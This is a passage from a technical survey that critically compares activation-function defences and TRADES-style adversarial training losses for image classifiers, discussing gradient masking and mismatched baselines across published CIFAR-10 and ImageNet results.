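Gradient masking probably explains the rise from 9% to 90% accuracy under PGD, which came with almost no loss of clean accuracy and no adversarial training. The next layer can undo any change of scale, so a low cap more likely works by saturating more units, which masks the gradient. Sooksatra and colleagues also measured how sensitive the class scores were to each pixel. For one image of a five, the sensitivities summed to 26.2 with ordinary ReLU and to exactly 0 with a cap of 0.1 or 0.01.

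Sooksatra and colleagues interpret zero gradients close to the original image as a sign of robustness, since a gradient attack that reaches such a point cannot continue, but this describes gradient masking. The Carlini-Wagner attack still found adversarial examples for most images on the capped networks, though it had no limit on the size of its changes, so the results don't show how large they were.

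The method also hasn't been shown to work beyond handwritten digits. Sooksatra and colleagues report that flat regions make larger networks hard to train, and they limit the technique to small datasets such as MNIST.

### Tent activations

Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, limited the range of inputs that a unit responds to, as well as the size of its output. Their activation function is

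f(x) = max(0, δ − |x|)

The tent activation peaks at δ when its input x is zero and falls to zero once x is at least δ from zero in either direction. An attacker can always increase a ReLU unit's output by raising its input, but raising a tent unit's input too far reduces its output to zero.

A network has to train from scratch with this function, but training needs no adversarial examples. The network learns δ along with its weights, and a penalty on δ keeps the tents narrow. If the tents start too narrow, most units output zero and the network cannot train, so Rozsa and Boult normalise the inputs to each tent and keep δ between 0.05 and 1.

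They compared tents with PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 0.032, or about 8/255. For a large network, accuracy averaged over six attacks was 73.5% with tents and 41.8% with adversarial training. That average is hard to interpret. PGD and a close relative gave almost identical results, so the average in effect counts the same result twice. DeepFool and one version of Carlini-Wagner had no fixed budget, so accuracy under them is not robust accuracy at 8/255.

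PGD lowered the accuracy of the network with the strongest penalty on δ by less than one percentage point, from 85.27% to 84.63%. It lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 86.72% to 51.56%. By comparison, Chen and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, which was also trained on images from a generative model, reached 71.70% under AutoAttack at nearly the same budget.

Ordinary training with a different activation function is very unlikely to beat that by 13 points. A failed attack is the more plausible explanation, especially since the best MNIST network with tent activations was less accurate on FGSM examples made for another network (73.90%) than on those made for itself (87.56%).

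### Rounded inputs and activations

A defender can also restrict the image before it enters the network. Clipping pixel values to the valid range doesn't help, because the attacker already has to produce a valid image. Feature squeezing instead rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Zantedeschi and colleagues tested it with two levels on MNIST and eight on CIFAR-10, using adversarial examples made for another network by taking a random step and then applying FGSM. Accuracy rose from 40.70% to 91.09% on MNIST, but only from 57.22% to 61.83% on CIFAR-10.

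Rounding suits handwritten digits because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a small change rarely moves a pixel past the midpoint. Photographs have pixel values everywhere in between. If these are rounded to eight levels, neighbouring levels are about 36/255 apart. When an attacker changes every pixel value by 8/255, about 22% of them cross into the next level and change by 36/255 after rounding, so the average change is still 8/255.

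Even on MNIST, the squeezed network was easier to fool when the attack used the network's own gradients. The average relative change that FGSM needed to succeed fell from 0.202 to 0.143.

In *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018) rounded the activations inside the network. They passed each activation through tanh, which squeezes it between −1 and 1, and rounded the result to between two and eight levels. In a second version, the network learned the boundaries between the levels.

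This method still requires the computation of adversarial training, because the networks trained on PGD examples throughout. With four levels and learned boundaries, a CIFAR-10 network reached 79.83% accuracy under PGD, compared with 48.70% for the same architecture with ReLU. Clean accuracy fell from 87.59% to 85.76%. Accuracy was lower under FGSM than under PGD, at 76.37%, although PGD should be the stronger attack.

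Lin, Gan and Han re-implemented the method in *Defensive Quantization* (2019) and found severe gradient masking. When they used adversarial examples that did not depend on the network's gradients, the network was no more robust than one without rounding.

Lin and colleagues also tested rounding activations to a fixed number of levels, which engineers do to make networks smaller and faster. To keep gradients available, they computed gradients as if rounding left every value unchanged. Under FGSM, a large CIFAR-10 network classified 39.3% of images correctly with unrounded activations, 30.2% with 32 levels and 14.1% with eight. Rounding to 32 levels lowered clean accuracy only from 94.8% to 94.7%.

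They traced the loss to the size of the disturbance. After the first layer, rounding to eight levels brought the activations of clean and attacked images closer together when ε was small, but pushed them further apart once ε exceeded about 3/255. Deeper in the network, the disturbance had grown relative to the activations, so more values were rounded to the wrong level. Thresholding carries the same risk, though it has only one boundary on each side of zero.

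Motivated by the product bound, Lin and colleagues then added a training penalty that keeps each layer from stretching distances. With the strongest penalty they tried, accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, was 49.1% without rounding and 51.8% with rounding to 32 levels. The penalty added nearly ten points, while the rounding added fewer than three.

### JumpReLU

Erichson and colleagues designed JumpReLU so that anyone could add it to a trained network. It sets an activation to zero if it is at or below a threshold κ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Ordinary ReLU is the special case κ = 0. Users choose one κ for all layers by checking how much clean accuracy the network loses.

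The tests used networks with ordinary training and networks trained on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples. The attack was seven-step white-box PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Earlier training | Clean, before → after | PGD, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | ordinary | 89.46 → 87.52 | 6.38 → 18.56 |
| Small convolutional network | adversarial | 87.93 → 86.19 | 51.88 → 56.70 |
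| Wide residual network | ordinary | 94.31 → 92.58 | 0.37 → 0.95 |
| Wide residual network | adversarial | 93.72 → 93.01 | 60.43 → 67.89 |

In the wide residual network, which is closer to what people use, the threshold helped very little without adversarial training. With adversarial training it appeared to add more than seven points, but this was measured with seven steps of PGD, which is a weak test. Erichson and colleagues found that the attack needed more steps to fool a network with JumpReLU as often as it fooled the original network, so part of the gain comes from stopping the attack early.

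Their measurements of the smallest successful change also depended heavily on the attack. For the adversarially trained wide network, DeepFool needed an average change of 6.4% of the image's size without JumpReLU and 44.4% with it. A trust-region attack, which they considered stronger, needed 4.8% and 6.1%. The true smallest change cannot be larger than the one the stronger attack found, so JumpReLU increased it far less than the DeepFool measurements alone would indicate.

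### Thresholds from a scan of the data

The method Chen and colleagues published at the WACV computer vision conference in 2026 is similar to JumpReLU, and the two functions are identical when applied after a ReLU. Unlike JumpReLU, it also handles the negative activations that activation functions other than ReLU produce, and it gives each layer its own threshold.

The scan that sets the thresholds runs in tracking mode, which records b, the largest value at each insertion point, without changing any activations. In inference mode, the software keeps b fixed and sets every activation x with |x| ≤ c^r · b to zero. The fraction c^r is the only setting and is the same for all layers. For example, if b is 10 at some layer and c^r = 2⁻⁷, the software sets all activations from about −0.078 to 0.078 to zero.

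Chen and colleagues applied this to networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, without changing their weights. For CIFAR-10 they added a network trained with TRADES. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, a much harder test than those used on the earlier methods. Each cell below shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Setting | RST-AWP | DefEAT | LTD | AWP | TRADES |
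|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.25 / 60.04 | 86.54 / 57.30 | 85.21 / 56.94 | 85.36 / 56.17 | 85.34 / 52.86 |
| c^r = 2⁻⁸ | 88.82 / 60.96 | 86.88 / 57.81 | 85.28 / 57.28 | 85.80 / 56.53 | 85.57 / 52.97 |
| c^r = 2⁻⁷ | 89.50 / 62.76 | 87.40 / 59.55 | 85.98 / 59.25 | 86.19 / 57.85 | 85.78 / 53.80 |
| c^r = 2⁻⁶ | 87.88 / 61.96 | 84.59 / 61.08 | 85.59 / 60.63 | 84.55 / 59.21 | 85.49 / 55.37 |

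RST-AWP is AWP with extra images from another dataset. DefEAT leaves out training images that contribute little. LTD uses distillation, in which a network learns from another network's predictions.

At 2⁻⁷, robust accuracy rose by 0.94 to 2.72 points, and clean accuracy rose too. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gains at the same setting were about 0.7 to 1.9 points. DefEAT's gain on CIFAR-100 is uncertain because its starting accuracy is 31.13% in one of the paper's tables and 30.57% in another.

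Gains of one to three points are modest compared with those reported for tents and capped ReLU, but they are easier to believe because they were measured with AutoAttack and appear in ten networks trained in several different ways.

### How large the threshold should be

A higher c^r zeroes more activations. In the tables of Chen and colleagues' supplement, robust accuracy was higher at 2⁻⁷ than at 2⁻⁸ for all ten networks, and clean accuracy was higher for nine and equal for the tenth. The supplement nonetheless states that results at 2⁻⁸ surpass those at 2⁻⁷. Raising c^r to 2⁻⁶ increased robust accuracy further for every network except RST-AWP, but clean accuracy fell below the original for three of the five CIFAR-10 networks, by almost two points for DefEAT. At 2⁻⁵, clean accuracy dropped so far that Chen and colleagues did not test robustness.

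The range starts at 2⁻⁸ because many networks store numbers in 16 bits, and adding two such numbers that differ by a factor of 2⁸ or more can round the smaller one away. A lower threshold would remove values that the arithmetic may already lose.

The reported accuracy could be inflated if c^r was chosen using the same test images. Chen and colleagues say c^r should ideally be chosen by searching on a separate validation set. For ImageNet they took a shortcut, first looking for the value with the highest clean accuracy and then trying values close to it. They recommend 2⁻⁷ as a balance between clean and robust accuracy, based on the same comparison that supplies the results in the table.

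This probably had little effect on the CIFAR-10 results, because there were only three candidates and each raised robust accuracy for every network. It matters more for gains of a fraction of a point. The paper gives no error bars, on the grounds that the evaluation is standardised.

The gain on ImageNet was also small. Swin-L, a large vision transformer, went from 59.56% to 60.04% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, while its clean accuracy fell from 78.92% to 78.88%. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds using about 5,000 of the 1.2 million training images, and they report results for larger samples in the supplement.

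| Images scanned | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original) | 78.92 | 59.56 | |
| 5,000 | 78.88 | 60.04 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 78.92 | 59.97 | 0.41 |
| 20,000 | 78.90 | 59.81 | 0.25 |

Scanning four times as many images halved the gain. This is odd, because higher thresholds usually meant more robustness on CIFAR-10, and a larger sample tends to contain larger maxima, which raise the thresholds. The method depends on a single extreme value per layer, so one unusual image can change a threshold for every later input. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to outliers.

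### Why thresholding might help

The paper uses Lemma 2 to attribute the gains to a smaller Lipschitz constant, but measurements in the supplement give this explanation little support. Thresholding reduced the worst-case eigenvalue across the observed data by only about 5%, so the largest stretch, which is its square root, fell by only about 2.5%. If 24 successive layers each had a reduction of that size, the product bound would fall by nearly half, but that bound is already a large overestimate.

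Chen and colleagues also counted how many activations the thresholds set to zero. In Swin-L, these made up around 20% of the values entering the first fully connected layer of most blocks, and between 30% and 95% of those entering the second. They concede that zeroing even a large share of activations may not reduce the worst case much, because a single input can determine it.

Chen and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from choosing separately for each input which small activations to remove. They counted how often the threshold zeroed each position in a layer's input, then used the counts to choose which columns of the weight matrix to zero permanently. This version of Swin-L reached 59.71% robust accuracy, a gain of 0.15 points, compared with 0.48 for the full method.

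The paper attributes the difference to the flexibility of treating each input separately. That may be right, but the fixed version also lacks the jump at the threshold, and that jump can mislead a gradient attack. About two-thirds of the gain therefore depends on the part of the method that is hardest to test. The CIFAR-10 results raise a similar doubt, since RST-AWP at 2⁻⁶ scored 80.92% under a Carlini-Wagner attack but only 61.96% under AutoAttack.

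The rise in clean accuracy is better evidence that thresholding does something useful, because masked gradients cannot affect accuracy on unaltered images. With a threshold of 2⁻⁷, the five CIFAR-10 networks gained between 0.44 and 1.25 points of clean accuracy, and two to three times as much robust accuracy. Lemma 2 does not explain this. Chen and colleagues conjecture that training leaves some activations oscillating around zero, where ReLU has a corner, and that removing them stops different parts of the network from interfering with each other.

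The results from the larger networks fit this. Two wide residual networks that use SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU, had the following results at c^r = 2⁻⁸.

| Dataset | Clean, before → after | AutoAttack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25 → 93.20 | 70.69 → 71.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22 → 74.97 | 42.67 → 44.00 |

Clean accuracy fell slightly in both SiLU networks but rose at the same setting in nine of the ten ReLU networks. The SiLU networks were also larger and had been trained on generated images, so the activation function may not be the cause of the difference.

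A simpler explanation is that small activations carry little information about the image but some of the attacker's perturbation. The sparsity figures are not enough to test this, because they measure only the share of activations the function sets to zero, not how many an attack pushes over the threshold.

### What thresholding can save

Chen and colleagues started from adversarially trained networks, so they did not test whether the method protects an ordinary network. JumpReLU raised the wide residual network's result only from 0.37% to 0.95%, which suggests that the method would not protect one.

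Thresholding might still reduce the amount of data needed to improve a robust network. Some of the strongest robust networks train on 20 to 100 times as much data as the original dataset contains, and Chen and colleagues argue that thresholding can replace some of this extra data. DefEAT, which trains on less data than usual, reached 59.55% robust accuracy at c^r = 2⁻⁷, close to the 60.04% of the unmodified RST-AWP, which trains on extra images. At 2⁻⁶ DefEAT reached 61.08%, but its clean accuracy was 84.59%, compared with 88.25% for RST-AWP.

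The threshold only partly substitutes for the extra data. RST-AWP reaches 62.76% with the same threshold, so the extra data still brings an advantage. The comparison also mixes two architectures, since RST-AWP uses a 28-layer network and DefEAT uses a 34-layer one.

### Activation functions during adversarial training

Changing the activation function can also be combined with adversarial training. Sooksatra and colleagues tested this with their capped ReLU on MNIST. After PGD adversarial training, the network with a cap of 0.01 scored 95.43% under PGD, compared with 86.74% without a cap, but 89.21% under FGSM, compared with 91.85%. The lower of the two scores was about 2.5 points higher with the cap, while clean accuracy was 2.1 points lower.

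Smooth functions avoid the flat region that a cap creates. SiLU and GELU, which Swin-L uses, follow ReLU closely for large inputs but curve through zero, so the gradient changes gradually as the attack alters the image. The strongest networks in Chen and colleagues' experiments all use SiLU or GELU, but they differ too much from the ReLU networks in size and training data to show how much the activation function contributes. Newer designs replace the fixed cap or threshold with parameters, learned during training, that control how strongly each activation is amplified or damped. None of these functions reduces the number of passes that adversarial training needs.

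## Training comparisons of TRADES and ordinary adversarial training

TRADES uses the same attack loop as PGD adversarial training, so its value depends on whether it produces a more robust network. In the first experiments, its robust accuracy was almost ten percentage points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training. With matched settings and stronger attacks, the lead shrank to one or two points, and TRADES had lower clean accuracy by about the same amount.

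### One step of TRADES

With the CIFAR-10 settings of Zhang and colleagues, one training step goes as follows.

1. The software draws 128 images, runs them through the network and records the predicted probabilities.
2. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value. The budget, ε, is 0.031, just under 8/255.
3. It runs the altered images through the network and computes the KL divergence between the recorded predictions and the new ones. It then moves each pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that increases the divergence and clips the result to the budget. It does this ten times, with the weights frozen.
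4. It runs the original images and the finished adversarial examples through the network, adds β times the divergence to the cross-entropy loss on the originals, and updates the weights once.

Ordinary PGD uses the label to search for the input change that most reduces the network's confidence in the correct class. The TRADES attack instead searches for the change that moves the predicted class probabilities furthest from those for the original input, which doesn't require the label.

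The noise is necessary because the divergence between two identical predictions is zero, which is its lowest possible value. At the unaltered image the gradient is therefore zero for every pixel value, and an attack that started there would never move. Ordinary PGD can start from the original image, because the cross-entropy loss usually has a slope there. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, give an approximation for small changes δ that makes this easy to see:

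KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities change as the input moves in each direction. The gradient of this expression is Fδ, which is zero when δ is zero but usually not otherwise. The noise is about a thirtieth of the perturbation budget, so the first gradient is tiny, but the attack still moves each pixel value by the full 0.007 because it uses only the gradient's sign.

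### What each loss rewards

Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. The network predicts (0.7, 0.3) for the original image and (0.5, 0.5) for the attacked one. We set β to 6, the value that Zhang and colleagues used for their most robust CIFAR-10 network and that *SORA* still uses. For simplicity, we compute both losses on the same attacked image.

- Ordinary adversarial loss: −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69
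- Clean part of the TRADES loss: −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.357
- Divergence: 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082
- TRADES loss: 0.357 + 6 × 0.082 ≈ 0.85

The two totals are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. The difference between the methods appears when the predictions change. The table gives the probability of the correct class.

| Original image | Attacked image | Ordinary adversarial loss | TRADES loss, β = 6 |
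|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The ordinary adversarial loss depends only on the attacked image and rewards confidence in the correct label for that image. TRADES rewards agreement between the predictions for the original and attacked images. If the network becomes more confident about the original image but not about the attacked one, the TRADES loss nearly triples. The network can lower this loss by becoming less confident about the original image, which does not make it more robust.

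β controls how strong this effect is. If the attacked prediction stays at 0.5, the TRADES loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.57 on the original image. With β = 1, the best value is about 0.78. A high β therefore makes the network cautious on clean images.

### The results of 2019

Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD.

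| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by another 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5. Between 4 and 5, clean accuracy fell three times as much as robust accuracy rose. On MNIST, an easier task, the same range of β raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The sweep confirms that β controls the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy, but it includes no network trained with ordinary adversarial training, so it can't show which method is better.

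To compare TRADES with ordinary adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network with 34 layers. With β = 6, its robust accuracy was 56.61%, compared with 47.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. A thousand steps of PGD lowered the 56.61% only to 56.43%. The TRADES network's clean accuracy was lower, at 84.92% compared with 87.30%. With β = 1, TRADES did better on both measures, with 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy. On MNIST, robust accuracy was nearly equal, at 96.07% for TRADES and 96.01% for ordinary adversarial training.

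TRADES also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. Other competitors' attacks had to change images 11.41% more, on average, to fool the TRADES entry than to fool the runner-up. This is good evidence that the robustness was real, because the attackers were independent and saw only the predicted labels. It is weaker evidence for the benefit of the TRADES loss, since competition entries differ in many other ways.

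The same experiments show that the loss depends on the attack loop for robustness. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with an older method that compares the predictions for an image and a copy with random noise. This avoids the computationally intensive attack loop, but robust accuracy was 0.15%. A method that penalised the size of the gradient gave 0% robust accuracy. Both networks kept about 95% clean accuracy.

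### Early stopping and weight decay

The comparison between TRADES and the network of Mądry and colleagues was uneven in at least one way. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, point out that the TRADES code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped training one epoch later, when robust accuracy is usually near its peak. Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs without early stopping.

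Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training early too, as had been done for TRADES. Under the attack from the TRADES experiments, their PGD network reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Under their own, slightly stronger version of the attack, PGD training reached 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%. When they ran the TRADES code for the full training schedule, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. TRADES is therefore also prone to robust overfitting, and much of its original lead over PGD training came from early stopping.

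Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all recent improvements to adversarial training. But Pang and colleagues found a flaw in this comparison when they checked the settings of 21 published methods. The TRADES code used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, while Rice and colleagues trained their PGD networks with 5 × 10⁻⁴. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. Its exact value makes little difference in ordinary training on clean images, and researchers seldom treat it as important.

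Weight decay makes a large difference in adversarial training. When Pang and colleagues trained the 34-layer network with PGD, raising the weight decay from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%, while clean accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. With TRADES, raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ added 2.3 points under AutoAttack in this network and 3.8 points in one twice as wide.

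A second difference is in batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their mean and variance. The TRADES code used averages stored during training ("eval mode") when making adversarial examples, while Rice and colleagues used the statistics of the current batch ("train mode"). With PGD training, eval mode raised the 34-layer network's clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 points.

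These settings are enough to reverse the ranking. When each method uses the settings from its original code, Pang and colleagues report accuracy under ten-step PGD of 56.60% for PGD training and 54.58% for TRADES, a gap close to the one Rice and colleagues found. When both use the higher weight decay and train mode, TRADES leads by 57.41% to 56.60%.

### Matched comparisons under AutoAttack

Pang and colleagues report six pairs of networks in which one network was trained with each loss and both had the same architecture, weight decay and batch normalisation mode, though they did not design their tables to compare the losses. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 8/255. The wide network has twice as many units per layer as the standard one.

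| Network | Weight decay | Mode | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | train | 86.14 / 48.72 | 84.50 / 50.94 |
| Standard | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | train | 86.07 / 52.19 | 84.04 / 53.83 |
| Standard | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | eval | 87.38 / 51.93 | 85.48 / 53.80 |
| Wide | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | train | 86.73 / 49.03 | 84.50 / 51.18 |
| Wide | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | train | 86.97 / 53.26 | 85.87 / 54.22 |
| Wide | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | eval | 87.62 / 53.14 | 86.43 / 54.39 |

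In all six pairs, TRADES was more robust than ordinary adversarial training, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, and less accurate on clean images, by 1.1 to 2.2 points. Both differences averaged 1.7 points, which suggests that TRADES with a high β gains about one point of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. Ordinary adversarial training might be able to reach the same combination of clean and robust accuracy, for instance by using a larger ε.

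Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods more deliberately in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained 28-layer wide residual networks with ten-step PGD, used separate validation images to choose the stopping point, and tested with parts of AutoAttack plus another strong attack. Ordinary adversarial training reached 50.80% robust accuracy and 84.85% clean accuracy, while TRADES reached 51.91% and 82.74%. Gowal and colleagues present this as a contradiction of Rice and colleagues, since both methods stopped early and TRADES was still more robust.

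TRADES's lead of 1.1 points is probably not due to chance, because ten runs of ordinary adversarial training had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points. The TRADES figure comes from the better of two runs, judged on validation images, while the figure for ordinary training is an average. This difference could account for only a small part of the gap. But in the same experiments, averaging a network's weights over the course of training brought improvements as large as those from TRADES, without extra gradient computations.

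The smallest published gap is between the baselines in the AWP experiments, where TRADES reached 53.08% AutoAttack accuracy and ordinary adversarial training reached 52.60% on the same 34-layer architecture. These baselines may be less well matched than they look, because *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists the same 53.08% for a TRADES network with 84.92% clean accuracy, which is the clean accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' original network. If the 53.08% belongs to that network, it reflects the lower weight decay, and the gap understates what TRADES can do.

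### What TRADES offers beyond a point or two

The best argument for TRADES may be that β directly controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Users can set β to 1 if they care mostly about clean images, or to 6 if they expect attacks. Ordinary adversarial training has no comparable setting in its loss.

The divergence penalty in TRADES needs no labels, which could be another advantage when unlabelled data is available. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled images improve robustness a great deal. But ordinary adversarial training can use them too, if another classifier guesses the labels first. Gowal and colleagues did this with 500,000 extra images. Robust accuracy rose by 7.6 points with ordinary adversarial training, to 58.41%, and by 7.5 points with TRADES, to 59.45%. TRADES kept its lead of about one point but did not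 benefit more from the extra data in that experiment.

TRADES may gain more than ordinary adversarial training from being combined with other methods. Adding AWP to the two baselines above raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 3.1 points for TRADES and 1.4 for ordinary adversarial training.

It also does well when training starts from an existing network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared the two losses on 40 pretrained networks and six small datasets, with three ways of fine-tuning each network. Both losses used the same attack, ten steps of a PGD variant on the cross-entropy loss with ε = 4/255. The original TRADES uses an attack that increases the divergence instead, but using the same attack for both isolates the effect of the training loss. The researchers tuned the settings for each combination separately, so neither method had to use the other's weight decay.

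TRADES did better overall than ordinary adversarial training, and its advantage grew with network size. The advantage was clear for convolutional networks and for hybrids of convolution and attention, but the two losses were about equal for purely attention-based networks. Of the nine best combinations (the top three in each size class), eight used TRADES. One small network made that list with both losses, and its accuracy across all datasets and five test conditions averages 48.9% with TRADES and 42.9% with ordinary adversarial training. Those conditions include clean images and common corruptions such as blur, so the six-point gap doesn't measure robust accuracy alone. The network also ranks near the top of its size class, so its results may not be typical.

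The study also reports that robustly pretrained networks did best when fine-tuning used a different loss from pretraining. All of these networks were pretrained with ordinary adversarial training, so the different loss was always TRADES. The result may simply be another case of TRADES doing better than ordinary adversarial training.

### MART

The TRADES penalty pulls the attacked prediction towards the clean one even when the clean one is wrong. If the network thinks a photograph of a cat is a dog, the penalty rewards it for continuing to think so under attack, and only the clean loss pushes the other way. MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, treats such images differently. *Robust Alignment* (2026) sets its loss beside that of TRADES, and in the notation used above it is

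BCE( f(x′), y ) + λ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) · ( 1 − p_y(x) )

BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy, which adds a penalty on the most likely wrong class to the usual loss. λ multiplies the agreement penalty, as β does in TRADES. The term p_y(x) is the probability the network gives the correct label for the unaltered image. If that probability is 90%, the agreement penalty is also weighted by 0.1, and if it is 20%, by 0.8. MART therefore trains the network directly on the correct label for the attacked image, as ordinary adversarial training does, and enforces agreement mainly on images that the network classifies wrongly or with low confidence.

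MART looks best under weak attacks. In the AWP baselines, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 58.56% for MART, 56.33% for TRADES and 56.10% for ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, MART fell to last place at 51.10%, behind TRADES at 53.08% and ordinary adversarial training at 52.60%. Gowal and colleagues attribute such drops to moderate gradient masking. In their most extreme case, a very large MART network had 71.08% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under stronger attacks.

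In the matched comparison without extra data, MART equalled TRADES at 51.93% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was two points lower still, at 80.51%. With the 500,000 extra images, its robust accuracy was 58.25%, slightly below that of ordinary adversarial training. MART has no consistent advantage under strong attacks.

### Splitting the divergence

Later work looks more closely at the KL term. In the TRADES loss, the gradient flows through both predictions, and its effect on each can be computed. Write p for the clean probabilities and q for the attacked ones. The gradient of KL(p ‖ q) with respect to the network's raw score for class i is

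- q_i − p_i, for the attacked image
- p_i · ( ln(p_i/q_i) − KL(p ‖ q) ), for the original image

In the example with predictions of 0.7 and 0.5 for the correct class, the penalty's gradients are −0.20 for the attacked score and +0.18 for the clean one. Training moves scores against the gradient, so the penalty pushes the attacked score up and the clean score down almost equally. The clean loss contributes −0.30 to the clean score's gradient, but the penalty, which has a weight of 6, contributes about +1.07, so the step makes the network less confident about an image it had right. In practice the same weights produce both predictions, so the two scores can't move independently.

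Decoupled-KL losses split the KL divergence into two terms that together give the same gradients. One is a weighted squared error that acts on the clean prediction, and the other is a cross-entropy that acts on the attacked prediction and uses the clean one as its target. Researchers can then weight each term differently, for example so that the penalty lowers clean confidence less.

### Objectives from 2025 and 2026

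Another response is to replace the clean prediction with a better target. Some methods alter an image within the budget to make the network more confident in the correct class, producing an *inverse* adversarial example. They then train the network to bring its prediction for the attacked image closer to its prediction for the inverse example. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* that the added confidence often comes from the image's background. Their method, HICAT, estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads the network, subtracts the background's contribution accordingly, and uses the corrected prediction as the target in a KL penalty.

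They trained HICAT and its competitors on CIFAR-10 with the same 28-layer architecture, weight decay and 100-epoch schedule.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MART | 82.99 | 50.67 |
| AWP | 82.67 | 51.90 |
| UIAT (inverse examples) | 82.94 | 52.17 |
| DHAT (always subtracts the background) | 83.95 | 53.10 |
| HICAT | 85.92 | 54.56 |

HICAT improved on UIAT by 2.4 points of robust accuracy and 3.0 points of clean accuracy. This is more interesting than the usual TRADES result because both measures rose. But the comparison leaves out plain TRADES and plain PGD training, so it does not show HICAT's gain over either. HICAT also uses more compute than TRADES because it needs a second search for the inverse examples and several auxiliary networks.

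Some of its other baselines may not come from matched runs. On a 34-layer network, MART has 84.17% clean and 51.10% AutoAttack accuracy, the same figures as in the 2020 AWP experiments. Luo and colleagues may have copied them instead of retraining the network.

Wei and colleagues move the divergence from the training loss into the attack. They object that an ordinary attack can raise the loss without changing which class the model ranks first, and they call these cases "pseudo-attacks". Their simpler method searches for the image that maximises cross-entropy plus divergence, then trains on clean and attacked images with cross-entropy alone. TRADES, by contrast, uses the label only to update the weights, not to find the attacked image. Their AutoAttack tests limit the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5, but training allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, so their robust accuracies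 can't be compared with the others here.

AI systems have also begun to propose losses of this kind. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI models to improve machine learning methods, includes an adversarial training task. The entry from Qwen 3.6 Plus, a language model, made its adversarial examples by maximising the divergence, as TRADES does, and trained on

CE( f(x), y ) + w · CE( f(x′), y ) + 6w · KL, with w = 1 − p_y(x′)

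This method combines the TRADES loss with ordinary adversarial training and gives more weight to images on which the attack succeeds, whereas MART bases its weight on the clean prediction. Among entries from five models, it ranked first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and last on MNIST.

Some researchers avoid the problem of mismatched settings by pairing every method with its own baseline. *TASER* (2026) adds a smoothness penalty, computed on images without adversarial changes, to PGD training and to TRADES and MART, both with and without AWP. For each method, it trains one network with the penalty and one without, using the same procedure. Any difference within a pair should then come from the penalty, not from a weight decay that happens to suit one loss.

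## Training comparisons of weight perturbation methods

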